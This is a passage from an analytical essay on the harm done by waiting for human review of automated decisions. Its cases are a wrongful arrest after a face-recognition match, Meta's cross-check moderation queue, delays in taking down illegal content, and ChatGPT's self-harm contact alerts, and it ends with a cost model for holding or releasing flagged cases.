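| 14 July to 20 October | 98 | Tennessee | Local probation matters and extradition |
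| 20 to 30 October | 10 | Tennessee | Transport to North Dakota |
| 30 October to 5 December | 36 | Fargo | Somebody to tell the detective she was there |
| 5 to 12 December | 7 | Fargo | Her lawyer's evidence |
| 12 to 24 December | 12 | Fargo | An interview and the dismissal of the charges |

Lipps was freed after a check of her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Her court-appointed lawyer had the records by 12 December, and she was released twelve days later, so the review of the evidence took about 7% of her time in jail. Police could have asked for the same records in June. They could also have compared her with the woman on film, who had a different build, features and tattoos, according to Lipps's complaint. Fargo police did not send the surveillance photos to the state's face recognition specialists until March 2026, three months after her release. The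 specialists then suggested other suspects.

### Time lost to procedure

The face match can't fairly be blamed for all 163 days. In her complaint, described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Lipps says she stayed in the Tennessee jail while the authorities there resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. Fargo's police told CNN they could not determine whether the delay came from the probation matter or from her contesting extradition. A prompt check in Fargo might not have freed her in July, and nobody has established how many of the 108 days in Tennessee she would have spent in jail without the Fargo warrant.

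The 36 days in Fargo are easier to explain. The prosecutor's office knew on 30 October that she had arrived. She appeared in court the next day, and the judge set bail at $100,000, which she could not pay. Zibolski says his department learned of her arrival only on 5 December, because the jail and the prosecutor had no easy way to tell detectives. He said in KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) that earlier notice would have let detectives resolve the case sooner.

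His detectives may have had that notice. Lipps's lawyers told CNN they had seen a 14 July email informing North Dakota officers of the arrest. infojubjub's *Fargo Police Knew About Angela Lipps Arrest Months Earlier*, a summary of a report by the television station Valley News Live, reports that six Fargo detectives were on the email. After notice on 5 December, the police, the prosecutor and the defence took 19 days to secure her release. At the same pace from 14 July, the Fargo charges would have been dropped by 2 August.

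Lipps waited because nobody had put her case in front of a reviewer, unlike the claimants in ID.me's video queue, who waited because the referees were busy. Hiring more detectives would therefore have done little for her, but a telephone call from the jail might have saved five weeks. Fargo's police have since started working with the sheriff on a formal system for such notices. Under the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use*, officers should also submit every suspect image from an incident, which would have caught the original mistake.

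Lipps could not rely on the constitutional right to a prompt hearing after an arrest without a warrant either, because a judge had already signed a warrant. She lost her home, car, belongings and dog, according to Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026). The prosecutor dropped the charges in a way that allows them to be refiled, and in March Zibolski still said he did not know who was involved in the fraud. Lipps is suing for $10 million. The city denies her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

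Her case is one of more than a dozen known wrongful arrests in the United States after face matches, which the ACLU of Georgia lists in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. To work out how often arrests that begin with a face match are wrongful, we would also need to know how many such arrests there were and how many wrongful ones never became known.

### What detention does to a case and a career

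Few people spend five months in jail because of a mistaken match, but much shorter stays can also do lasting harm. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) studied American courts that assign bail judges almost at random. Some judges detain more people than others, so similar defendants can have different chances of release. The researchers linked court files to tax records and found that detention made a conviction significantly more likely, mainly because detained people pleaded guilty more often.

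Detention also reduced people's chance of having a formal job by nearly 10 percentage points, according to a later review by Dobbie and Yang (2021). They received less in unemployment benefits and tax credits as well. Dobbie and Yang calculate that someone who spends three days in jail awaiting the outcome of a case loses $29,000 on average over a working life.

The guilty pleas may explain much of this. In *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, an earlier version of the study, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016) argued that people in jail bargain from a weaker position and that the resulting conviction puts employers off, though they called the evidence on employment "suggestive". If they are right, a long wait can stop a mistake from ever being found. An innocent person who pleads guilty to go home ends the case before anyone has checked the match,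 and the police will count the flag as correct.

The study's $29,000 figure comes from comparing people whom judges detained with people they released. A detained person may stay much longer than three days, so the figure does not mean that each day in jail costs about $10,000. Stevenson (2016) found that among people in Philadelphia with bail of $500 or less, only 51% paid the $50 deposit within three days, and a quarter were still in jail when their cases ended. Judge assignments therefore give good evidence that detention does harm, but much weaker evidence about how much harm each day adds.

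The estimates also apply only to defendants whom some judges would detain and others would release. Nearly every judge may well detain a fugitive on a felony warrant from another state, as Lipps appeared to be.

For people waiting on a risk score, the most important gap in the evidence concerns the wait before the first hearing. According to Dobbie and Yang, an arrested person in most of the United States first sees a judge after one or two days. Everyone in the study had reached that hearing, whether or not the judge then released them, so comparing judges can't show how the wait affected them.

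### Skipping the judge in Kentucky

A programme in Kentucky comes closer to measuring this wait. After an arrest there, an official collects information about the person and presents it to a judge within 24 hours, usually by phone. The judge decides in a few minutes. Between 2013 and 2017, the state phased in automatic release, without a judge's decision, for people with low risk scores who were arrested for certain minor offences, such as shoplifting. Anyone with a higher score or a more serious charge still needed one, so a few points on the risk scale could determine whether a person waited in a cell for the call.

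Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, compared eligible and ineligible people in the same counties before and after the change. Before the change, 76% of eligible people were already getting out within a day. The programme raised that share by about 14 percentage points and cut the group's total time in jail by about 42%, or 223,000 hours a year. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

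Much of this came from abolishing money bail for the group, not from saving time. But in some counties, judges had mostly been giving such people unsecured bail, which lets them leave without paying and owe money only if they misbehave. The main change for these people was that they got out sooner, without waiting for a judge. Albright found minimal effects on missed court dates and rearrests, so the hours they had spent in jail waiting for a human had brought little measurable benefit.

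Albright's results qualify the earlier study more than they confirm it. Albright points out that comparisons between judges may not predict the effects of a policy more lenient than any judge, and that people may behave differently once a whole system changes. But Albright measured time in jail and misconduct, not convictions or jobs, so we can't use the Kentucky figures to estimate how much an extra day in jail harms the person held. We can also learn little from them about people with high scores or serious charges, whom the programme left out.

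### Releasing people before the check

The main argument for holding people until the review is that some of them are dangerous, and there is evidence for this. Dobbie and colleagues found that detention reduces crime before trial and missed court dates, although they detected no effect on later crime. In Kentucky, the people who no longer had to pay money bail had worse outcomes than those who would have had unsecured bail. About 4.6% of those who would otherwise have avoided rearrest were rearrested, and Albright estimates that the state spared ten people a longer stay in jail for each additional rearrest.

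Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends partly on how many of the detained people turn out to be innocent. Suppose police can arrest 100 people on similar flags. Each guilty person who stays free commits one offence every 100 days on average, and each innocent person loses their job after more than three days in jail. With these invented rates, the results are:

| Later cleared | Time until the check | If held: innocent days in jail | If held: innocent people who lose jobs | If released: extra offences |
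|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 1 day | 10 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 10 of 100 | 30 days | 300 | 10 | 27 |
| 50 of 100 | 1 day | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50 of 100 | 30 days | 1,500 | 50 | 15 |

If police later clear 10 people, innocent people spend a total of about 11 days in jail for each offence the hold prevents. If police clear 50, the total is 100 days. These ratios are the same for a one-day check and a 30-day check, because a longer wait increases both the harm of detention and the danger of release. Job losses, however, depend on the length of the hold. A one-day hold causes none, but a 30-day hold causes more than three for each offence prevented when half the people are innocent. Many people who would accept holding a violent-crime suspect overnight would reject holding them for a month on the same evidence.

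Nobody knows what share of the people police arrest after a facial recognition match are innocent. The number prosecutors eventually clear is probably an undercount, because it leaves out innocent people who pleaded guilty.

Detaining someone over a mistaken match also leaves the real offender free, which weakens the safety argument for detention. That argument is stronger for a high risk score, because the person detained might really commit a crime if released. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) concerns Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, whom a face search wrongly flagged as the man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Detaining a suspect in such a crime would seem very urgent, but arresting Dillon didn't protect any child from the man who committed it, and it may have given the police a reason to stop looking for that man.

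Police can avoid much of this dilemma by checking before the arrest, so that an innocent person doesn't wait in jail. They can't always do this, since a violent suspect may attack again or flee. In Fargo they had time, because the prosecutor kept the file for 29 days before charging Lipps, and another 13 days passed before her arrest. A request for her bank records during those six weeks need not have delayed the charge or the arrest.

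## Harmful posts left online and warnings sent late

A doubtful post usually stays online while it waits for a human reviewer, so any harm from the delay falls on the people the post depicts, threatens or misleads. They may not know that a review is under way.

A similar wait occurs when a chatbot company's software flags a user who may be about to hurt themselves, and an employee has to check the warning before it goes to someone who could help.

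### Extra reviews for prominent accounts

Much of what outsiders know about such queues comes from cross-check, the extra layer of review at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents about it from a former employee, Frances Haugen. Meta then asked for advice from the Oversight Board, a body it had set up to review its moderation decisions. The Board published its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* in December 2022.

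Meta built cross-check to avoid removing posts by mistake. It was trying to enforce its rules against content about 100 million times a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes daily. When Meta finds that an ordinary user's post breaks the rules, it normally removes the post or covers it with a warning screen. If the account was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up and went through as many as five reviews:

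1. Software or a first reviewer finds that the post breaks a rule.
2. A regional team that knows the country and its language looks at the post. This team can clear it but can't remove it.
3. If the regional team also finds a violation, the post goes to the Early Response Team, which can remove it. This team can also make exceptions, for example for newsworthy posts.
4. In difficult or risky cases, the Early Response Team consults subject experts and Meta's policy, communications and legal staff.
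5. In rare cases, senior executives decide.

A single reviewer could end the process at any stage by clearing a post, but removing it took at least three findings that it broke the rules. The posts that stayed in the queue longest therefore tended to be the ones that reviewers repeatedly found to break the rules.

In 2021 Meta added a second track, open to posts by anyone. An algorithm selects flagged posts that Meta may have misjudged, considering the topic's sensitivity and the post's likely reach. These posts also stay online while they await review, but the regional teams had to review posts from listed accounts first. If nobody reviewed an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty.

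### Twelve days for an American post

Meta gave the Oversight Board these figures for listed accounts:

| | Time |
|---|---|
| Internal goal for the regional team's review | 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity |
| Average time to a final decision | More than 5 days |
| Average for the United States | About 12 days |
| Average for Afghanistan and Syria | About 17 days |
| Longest case | 222 days |

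The goal covers only the second stage, while the averages cover the whole process, so a decision on a post could take much longer than the goal even if the second stage meets it.

The overall average was probably well above five days. About 42% of the posts in this queue came from the United States or Canada. If all of those took 12 days, the average would be five days even if reviewers had settled every other case instantly. The figures may also cover different periods.

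Meta said that the posts that waited longest were ones it had classed as low-severity, such as spam, which waited behind suspected hate speech. This ordering is sensible, but it failed in the best-known case, when the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without their consent to an account with more than 100 million followers. According to press reports that the Board cites, the video stayed up for over a day, and an internal Meta review found that it had 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram before the company removed it. Meta attributed the delay to a backlog.

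The Oversight Board found it hard to understand how such a post could fail to reach the front of any queue that put serious cases first. Meta usually disables the account for this violation, but it told the Board that it had only removed the content.

### Why Meta accepted the delay

Meta told the Board that it generally considered preventing mistaken removals more important than limiting views of harmful posts, because of "the perception of censorship". Its examples were journalists in conflict zones, whose reports on armed groups can look like support for them, and people who share a hateful post to condemn it. Software easily misjudges such posts, and a mistake could keep important news from millions of readers.

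But the lists also included advertisers and celebrities, some of them chosen for the money they spent or brought in. Meta graded accounts partly by how senior an executive would have to handle the complaint if it removed something by mistake. The United States and Canada, where Meta earns the most per user, accounted for 42% of the posts in the queue but 9% of Facebook's monthly users. The Board concluded that Meta had designed cross-check more to satisfy business concerns than to protect vulnerable speakers.

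A moderator who removes a celebrity's post too early may have to answer to the chief executive, so moderators leave the post up while the people it harms wait for a review. A footballer's staff can call someone at Meta, but a person who appears in a video he posted usually can't. Banks have the opposite bias and hold the money during a review, since their investigators fear blame for releasing it too early. In both cases, the organisation chooses the option that protects it from the more powerful complainant until the review is done.

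### The half-life of attention

Meta also told the Board that most views happen when content is fresh. The *half-life of attention* is the time a post takes to collect half of the views it will ever get. If interest fades at a steady rate, half of the remaining views arrive in the next half-life, half of what then remains in the one after that, and so on. For a half-life *H*, the share of views still to come after a time *t* is

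2^(−*t*/*H*).

This is the most that a removal at time *t* can prevent. The half-lives below are assumptions, since posts differ widely:

| Assumed half-life | Views still preventable after 1 hour | After 24 hours | After 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 6 hours | 89% | 6% | One in a million |
| 24 hours | 97% | 50% | 3% |

For a post with a half-life of six hours, a reviewer who meets Meta's 12-hour goal can still prevent a quarter of the views, while one who takes the full 120 hours can prevent practically none.

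Suppose Meta removed Neymar's video after exactly 24 hours, when it had 56 million views. If the rate of new views halved every six hours, the video already had 94% of the views it would ever have got, so removing it prevented fewer than four million. If a reviewer had removed it after one hour, it would have had about 6.5 million views. If the rate halved every 24 hours instead, the first hour would have brought about three million. On either assumption, removing it after one hour would have prevented around 50 million of the 56 million views.

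A harmful post does less additional damage with each hour it stays up, whereas for a household without unemployment pay, each week is worse than the last. This also reverses the lesson about averages, because a few quick decisions about posts can matter more than an even wait for everyone. Suppose one team reviews every post exactly 24 hours after it appears, while another reviews half of its posts after one hour and the other half after 47, which also averages 24. If a post's remaining views halve every six hours, the first team prevents 6% of the views and the second about 45%.

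It also makes first come, first served a poor rule for a backlog. If two posts are equally harmful and equally popular, a reviewer who has time for only one should normally take the newer one, because more of its views are still to come. A team that reviews its oldest cases first may spend the whole day on posts that nobody views any more.

View counts leave out some of the harm. A person shown in an intimate video may care more about one colleague finding it a month later than about yet another stranger watching it after millions already have. A threat can frighten its target for as long as it stays up, even if nobody else reads it. Removing such posts is therefore still worthwhile, even when it happens late. But deleting a post doesn't remove the copies people have saved, and they will make more copies the longer the original stays up. The Oversight Board warned that followers of a popular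 account will inevitably record and repost what it publishes.

### Simulating late removal

Researchers can't ethically spread illegal material to see how fast it travels, so they rely on records and models. Verdolotti (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, cites Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) as evidence that moderation reduces exposure to harmful content, though the effect varies substantially between platforms and policies. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, cite the same work among studies in which slower responses made moderation less effective. They then tried to measure how much delays matter for illegal content.

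The researchers used a European Union database in which platforms record their moderation decisions. They analyzed about 513,000 decisions from 2024 on content that the platforms had classed as illegal, and estimated the average time between posting and removal. The estimates were 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. They consider these estimates optimistic because their method gives little weight to the longest delays.

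They then simulated a social network of about 10,000 accounts, with connections taken from real Twitter data. Simulated users post messages and reshare what they see, favouring posts that are appealing, recent and popular. At each step, every illegal post has the same chance of removal, which the researchers set to produce a chosen average delay. A removed post disappears from every feed. They ran the simulation 70 times for each setting and compared the results with those from a network that removed nothing.

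| Average delay before removal | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Under 9 hours | Illegal content, its views and the number of people who see it all fall by about 95 to 100% |
| 1 day | Views and the number of people reached fall by about 60% |
| 46 days or more | The amount of illegal content in circulation hardly falls at all |

By this measure, removals on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube came too late to make any significant difference to how much illegal content was circulating.

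The share of views prevented falls faster with delay in the simulation than in the half-life calculation. If views have a constant half-life *H* and removal times vary at random around an average τ, as they do in the simulation, removal prevents a share *H*/(*H* + 0.69τ) of views. With a half-life of 25 hours, this formula matches the simulation's 60% for an average delay of one day. For an average delay of nine hours, it gives only 80%, while the simulation gives at least 95%. Resharing probably explains the difference, because removing a post before one group of followers passes it to the next prevents a whole chain of later views.

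The platform averages combine violations that took very different lengths of time. Copyright violations made up 92% of the YouTube records and took 276 days on average, whereas hate speech took 12. TikTok took one day for content that endangered children and 54 days for fraud. YouTube's average of 286 days is therefore a poor guide to how long a threat stays up there.

Truong and colleagues measured the delay from the moment of posting, which is a larger problem for anyone interested in review queues. Most platforms report a median delay of less than 24 hours once somebody has notified them, so much of the delay probably comes before anyone has noticed the post. Neither more reviewers nor a legal deadline that starts with the notice would do much to shorten that part. Cross-check is different because the wait begins after Meta has found a likely violation.

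The simulation also treats illegal posts as no more appealing than other posts. Delay does more harm than the researchers estimate if illegal posts are more engaging, and less if people are reluctant to share them, as is probably true of child abuse images.

### What hiding a post does to its author

If most of the harm comes from early views, hiding a suspicious post until somebody has checked it could prevent much of it. But the delay would then harm the post's author, who may have broken no rule.

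For listed accounts, Meta reported overturn rates between 30% and 90% in different periods over about a year, which suggests how often that would happen. With a six-hour half-life and a five-day wait, hidden posts that reviewers went on to clear would have lost almost their entire audience. A news report would be out of date after five days, and a candidate's post would be useless if it reappeared after the vote.

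When the queue is this slow, hiding a post or leaving it up until it is reviewed has nearly the same effect as removing or approving it, because the reviewer's decision comes too late to change much.

The Oversight Board has seen Meta wrongly remove an Indigenous artist's work against hatred, a news outlet's report about the Taliban, and a post showing the symptoms of breast cancer. People who post such content may depend on a review by someone who understands the context, but at the time of the Board's inquiry, cross-check sent only about 0.01% of the content Meta had marked for action to reviewers who could apply all of Meta's exceptions.

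An overturn rate isn't an exact measure of mistakes, however. Later reviewers can apply exceptions that the first reviewer can't, so some of the posts they clear did break the letter of a rule. They can also be wrong, and Meta's own research found that "incorrect overturns" were one reason people saw harmful posts that had been through cross-check. The Board saw no sign that Meta tracked whether cross-check's final decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones. The rates also concern Meta's rules and not the law, so a post that reviewers rightly remove may still be legal.

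On the second track, which is open to everyone, reviewers overturned about 80% of the original findings in early 2022 and about 70% that spring. Meta removed or restricted the posts that reviewers never reached. If those posts were like the reviewed ones, about 70 to 80% of these penalties were wrong. The true share may be lower, because the algorithm ranks posts partly by the likelihood of a mistake, and reviewers presumably start with the highest-ranked posts. Still, the Board thought it highly likely that Meta was penalising a significant number of posts that did not break its rules.

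When Meta hides a post late, the post has already had most of its views, so its author loses less of an audience than if Meta had hidden it at once. But the violation can also count as a strike against the account, and repeated strikes can stop someone from posting. Ordinary users miss their second review because reviewers handle prominent accounts first, which is a form of the scheduling problem known as starvation.

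A platform can limit a post without hiding it by showing it to fewer people, slowing its spread or putting a warning over it. Truong and colleagues recommend removing only the obvious cases immediately and reducing the visibility of the others while somebody assesses them. The Board wanted Meta to remove or hide severe violations during review, with a notice in place of each hidden post, and to use milder measures for less serious ones. It also suggested acting sooner on types of violation for which reviewers rarely overturn the decision. That would spare most innocent authors, since few of the hidden posts would be harmless.

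### What Meta has changed

Meta agreed, at least in part, to 26 of the Board's 32 recommendations, according to Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program*. In response to the recommendation on hiding severe content, Meta said it already removed some "extremely high severity" posts while they awaited review and made some others less visible. It gave no figures for how often it did this, and its claim is hard to reconcile with the Board's finding that cross-checked posts stayed fully accessible until review. Meta declined to use past overturn rates to guide its decisions on new posts, arguing that this could mean assuming a violation before the review.

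Review seems to have become much faster. Meta reports in the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* that it had cleared the backlog for listed accounts. For 90% of the cases that arose in the first half of 2023, the time to review and act had fallen by 96% compared with the previous six months. If the earlier wait was five days, the new one would be about five hours. With a six-hour half-life, removing a post after five hours can prevent more than half of its views, compared with one in a million after five days.

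That would be a large improvement, but the published figure doesn't include the starting point, and it leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, which would have included the 222-day case. The Board had also asked Meta to publish how many views harmful posts collect while they wait, which would measure the harm of delay directly. Meta refused, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the remaining delays do.

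The lists have apparently grown. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* reports about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups, on them in October 2021. According to *Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold to 799,000 US accounts by 2025* (Rijo, 2026), lawyers for New Mexico put the number at more than 799,000 in the United States alone in August 2025, up from 13,500 in November 2020.

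The 59-fold growth is doubtful. The Board found that a fifth of the listed entities were in the United States or Canada, which would be about 130,000 of the 660,000. The American list would have had to grow roughly tenfold in the eleven months to October 2021 to reach that number, so the 2020 figure may well count something narrower. Growth from around 130,000 to 799,000 is more plausible, though it would still mean six times as many accounts with a guaranteed place in the queue.

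New Mexico sued Meta for misleading the public. A jury found nearly 44 million violations of the state's consumer law, and in October 2026 a judge set a penalty of $25 billion. The case also covered privacy and other matters, but Rijo notes that the longest passage of the judgment is about cross-check. In recorded testimony, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he had not seen the list and could not say whether the company had followed the Board's advice. Law360's *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem* reports that he strenuously denied that the list contradicted Meta's public promises to take down harmful posts without exception.

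Meta has also tried to protect more users from mistakes. In March 2025, it consulted the Oversight Board about extending cross-check to more people (Turner, 2025, *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). It then put more money into a separate system in which several reviewers vote on the same post. Several votes should catch more errors, but they also take more of reviewers' time.

### Warnings about self-harm

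When someone tells a chatbot that they want to hurt themselves, the company behind it may be the only one who knows. OpenAI already alerted parents when a teenager with a linked ChatGPT account showed signs of acute distress, and in May 2026 it offered adults a similar service. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how an adult can name a friend, relative or carer for OpenAI to notify.

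The contact has to accept the role before the service starts. If OpenAI's software later detects a serious risk of self-harm in a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact themselves and suggests ways to begin. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, by text or in the app. The message says that self-harm came up and asks the contact to check in, but it includes no details of the conversation.

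People review every notification before it goes out, and OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. The user remains in danger during the review.

The human check mainly protects privacy. A novelist working on a suicide scene or a nurse asking about overdoses could set off the software, and a message to a relative can't be taken back. A false alarm might put some teenagers in more danger at home. People who fear such messages may also stop confiding in the chatbot or remove their contact, which OpenAI lets them do at any time. Too many false alarms could leave fewer users with a contact to warn. Contacts who receive several false alarms may stop taking warnings seriously.

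The hour matters most when the crisis is short, because a message sent after 50 minutes is too late for someone who acts on a suicidal thought within 20. ChatGPT still suggests crisis lines and emergency services in the meantime, but the service that messages a contact exists partly because some people in that state won't seek help themselves. For them, the message may be the only step that brings another person to help.

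Suppose the software flags 1,000 conversations, and 100 of these users are in real danger. Reviewers judge nine out of ten cases correctly, whether the danger is real or not. Suppose also that an immediate message would save five of the 100 but a message an hour later would not. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Message sent at once | Message sent after a one-hour review |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 900 | 90 |
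| People in danger whose contact hears nothing | 0 | 10 |
| People in danger for whom any message comes too late | 0 | Up to 5 |

The review prevents 810 false alarms, but it fails up to 15 people in danger. Ten of those failures come from reviewers' mistakes rather than the hour's delay, so a faster review would help only the other five. It could even do more harm than good if reviewers hurried and made more mistakes. OpenAI could reduce the ten by telling reviewers to send the message whenever they are in doubt, though this would cause more false alarms. Its standard already favors sending it, since reviewers need only find that the conversation *may* indicate a serious concern.

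The hour is a target, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the actual times. Meeting it reliably takes a lot of spare capacity. Take a single reviewer who averages ten minutes per case, or six an hour. In the M/M/1 model, the share of cases that take longer than a time *t* is

e^(−(μ − λ)*t*).

If five cases arrive per hour, warnings take one hour on average, and 37% take longer. To finish 95% within the hour, the reviewer can accept only about three cases an hour and has to be idle half the time. A larger team that shares one queue needs less idle time, but it must also cover nights, weekends and sudden surges, which may come after a widely reported suicide, when many people are in danger at once.

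## Choosing between an automated error and a slow review

When an automated decision is uncertain, the organisation that runs the software has four options. It can block the action or allow it without review, or it can refer the case to a reviewer and either hold or allow the action during the review. Each option does some harm on average, so the organisation can estimate the average harm of each and choose the least harmful. Chow's rule for machines that read print uses a similar comparison, with a fixed penalty for asking a human. When people are waiting for the decision, that penalty has to depend on how long they wait.

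### Four options for one shop

Suppose an online marketplace's software flags a small shop that may be taking money for goods it never sends. The software puts the chance of fraud at 30%. If the shop is honest, it makes a profit of $60 a day. If it is fraudulent, its buyers lose $200 a day. An honest shop that the marketplace closes by mistake needs 50 days to win an appeal, so it loses $3,000. A fraudulent shop that the marketplace clears runs for another 25 days before complaints close it, so buyers lose $5,000. (All of these numbers are invented.)

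Let *p* be the chance that the case is harmful, *F* the harm of a false positive and *N* the harm of a false negative. Each day the case waits for review, holding it does harm *h*₁ if it is legitimate, and releasing it does harm *h*₂ if it is harmful.

A review also has costs that don't depend on the wait. The reviewer's time, *r*, costs $50. Reviewers here are right nine times out of ten, and their mistakes do as much harm as the software's. The expected harm of those mistakes, *e*, is therefore 0.1 × (0.7 × 3,000 + 0.3 × 5,000) = $360.

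| Option | Expected harm | For this shop |
|---|---|---|
| Close it automatically | (1 − *p*)*F* | $2,100 |
| Leave it open automatically | *pN* | $1,500 |
| Refer it and suspend it (hold) | *r* + *e* + (1 − *p*)*h*₁*W* | $410 + $42 a day |
| Refer it and leave it open (release) | *r* + *e* + *ph*₂*W* | $410 + $60 a day |

Leaving the shop open is the better of the two automatic decisions, at $1,500. A referral costs $410 before anyone has waited, which leaves $1,090 to spend on waiting. The *break-even wait* is the length of wait at which deferring a case does as much expected harm as deciding it automatically:

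break-even wait = (cheapest automatic option − *r* − *e*) / daily harm of waiting.

With the shop suspended, this is 1,090/42, or about 26 days. With the shop open, it is about 18 days. If the review will take longer than 26 days, the marketplace does less harm by leaving the shop open.

It is best to suspend the shop during a review, even though the best automatic decision is to leave it open. Without a review, a wrongful closure lasts 50 days and an undetected fraud only 25, so closing the shop permanently is riskier. During a review, either mistake lasts equally long, and a day of suspension does less expected harm than a day of trading. A marketplace that left its software's provisional decision in force until the review ended would therefore let the shop keep trading, which is the more harmful choice on average.

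### What the length of the wait changes

Comparing the hold with the release is simpler than deciding whether to refer the case at all. Both include the same reviewer, the same mistakes and the same wait, so these cancel out. The hold does less harm when

(1 − *p*)*h*₁ < *ph*₂,

which is the same as *p* > *h*₁/(*h*₁ + *h*₂). For the shop, that means a chance of fraud above 60/260, or 23%. The wait, *W*, doesn't appear. As long as both harm rates are constant, a marketplace that should suspend the shop for a one-day review should also suspend it for a ten-day review.

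The wait does affect whether to refer the case. This table gives the best option for different chances of fraud, with everything else unchanged:

| Wait | Leave open automatically | Refer, leave open | Refer, suspend | Close automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Below 8% | 8 to 23% | 23 to 82% | Above 82% |
| 10 days | Below 12.5% | 12.5 to 23% | 23 to 79% | Above 79% |
| 25 days | Below 29% | Never | 29 to 68% | Above 68% |
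| 40 days | Below 37.5% | Never | Never | Above 37.5% |

As the wait grows, the marketplace should refer only the most doubtful cases, and if the wait exceeds about 39 days, it should refer none. The threshold between the two interim states stays at 23% until the release stops being useful.

If the rate of harm changes during the wait, the length of the wait can also affect which interim state is better. If the assistant's salary payment of 3,000 reais, from the start of the report, had a 5% chance of being fraudulent, releasing it would cost 150 reais on average. That figure would be the same however long the review took, because a thief would move the money within minutes. Holding the payment would cost 95% of 40 reais, or 38 reais, a day, so holding is better only if the review takes less than about four days. But a review can recover little of the money once a thief has moved it, so if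 the bank releases the payment, it might as well skip the review.

### The other people in the queue

The 26 days include only the harm of this shop's own wait, but if the reviewers are busy, a referral also delays everyone else. In the single-reviewer model, one more case adds μ/(μ − λ)² to the total waiting, where μ is the number of cases the reviewers can finish per day and λ is the number that arrive per day. Since *W* = 1/(μ − λ), this equals μ*W*².

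Suppose the marketplace's reviewers can finish ten cases a day, and all the cases resemble this one, so each day of waiting does $42 of expected harm. One more referral then does 42 × 10 × *W*² of harm, which reaches $1,090 when

*W* = √(1,090/420) ≈ 1.6 days.

The congestion cost reduces the break-even wait from 26 days to less than two. When the average wait is two days, the shop's own wait costs $84, but the referral adds 40 days of waiting across the whole queue, which costs $1,680. An organisation that considers only whether each customer's wait is tolerable will therefore refer far too many cases.

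The longer limit still applies when the delay has another cause. Angela Lipps waited in Fargo's jail partly because nobody told the detective she was there. That kind of delay doesn't make other people wait longer.

### Hiding posts or leaving them up

Meta left posts from accounts on its cross-check lists online during review, and reviewers overturned between 30% and 90% of the original findings, depending on the period. A 30% rate and a 90% rate lead to very different conclusions about whether posts should stay up while they wait for review.

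If 90% of flagged posts break no rule, hiding ten of them for a day silences nine innocent authors, while leaving them up exposes people to one violating post. Leaving them up therefore does less harm, unless a violating post does more than nine times as much harm per day as hiding an innocent one. If only 30% break no rule, three of the ten posts are innocent and seven are violating, so that threshold falls from nine to 3/7, or about 0.43. Hiding the posts is then better even if a violating post does only half as much harm per day as hiding an innocent one.

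The harm from a post isn't constant over time, since most views come early. Someone whose post is hidden also loses most of their audience early. If both harms are proportional to the number of views, they fall together, and the length of the wait again cancels out of the comparison.

Meta left the posts up at both ends of the range. This policy was less harmful across the whole range only if leaving up a violating post does less than 0.43 times as much harm as hiding an innocent one. That may be true of spam, but few people would say the same of threats or intimate images. Meta seems to have weighed its business interests as well.

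An average overturn rate also obscures differences between types of post. If reviewers overturn only one in ten findings about intimate images, for example, the ratio for those posts is 0.11, and hiding them is clearly better. This supports the Oversight Board's advice to hide the most severe violations during review. Meta gave up this way of distinguishing between types of post when it declined to use past overturn rates for new posts.

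These ratios depend on the reviewers' findings being correct. If reviewers cleared some posts that did break the rules, the share of innocent posts was lower than the overturn rate, and the ratios understate how often hiding posts was justified.

### Refunds held in 2024

The same method gives a rough limit for the American tax refunds held in 2024. The identity theft filters protected $4.2 billion, and 2.4 million of the returns they selected were legitimate, which works out to $1,750 protected per legitimate return. If the holds cost legitimate filers more than that on average, the harm to those filers was greater than the amount saved in stolen refunds.

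If the wait was five and a half weeks, this puts the limit on the harm rate at about $45 a day. A family that pays $270 in fees to borrow against its refund for four weeks loses about $10 a day, well below the limit, but a family that loses its car and then a job may lose much more than $45 a day.

The $45 limit only illustrates the method, because the wait comes from another year and another group. It covers everyone whose refund came late in the 2026 season, whatever the reason. If filers had waited only the 13 days that the tax agency took after they proved their identity, the limit would be $135 a day.

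The $1,750 is uncertain too. It leaves out the tax agency's own costs, which would lower the limit, and the long waits that identity theft victims avoided, which would raise it. It is also an average over all the filters, and one that catches obvious thieves may be well worth its holds while another does more harm than good. The average seems fairly stable. By TIGTA's figures, the filters protected about $950 per selected return in 2024 and $930 in 2025, up to late November.

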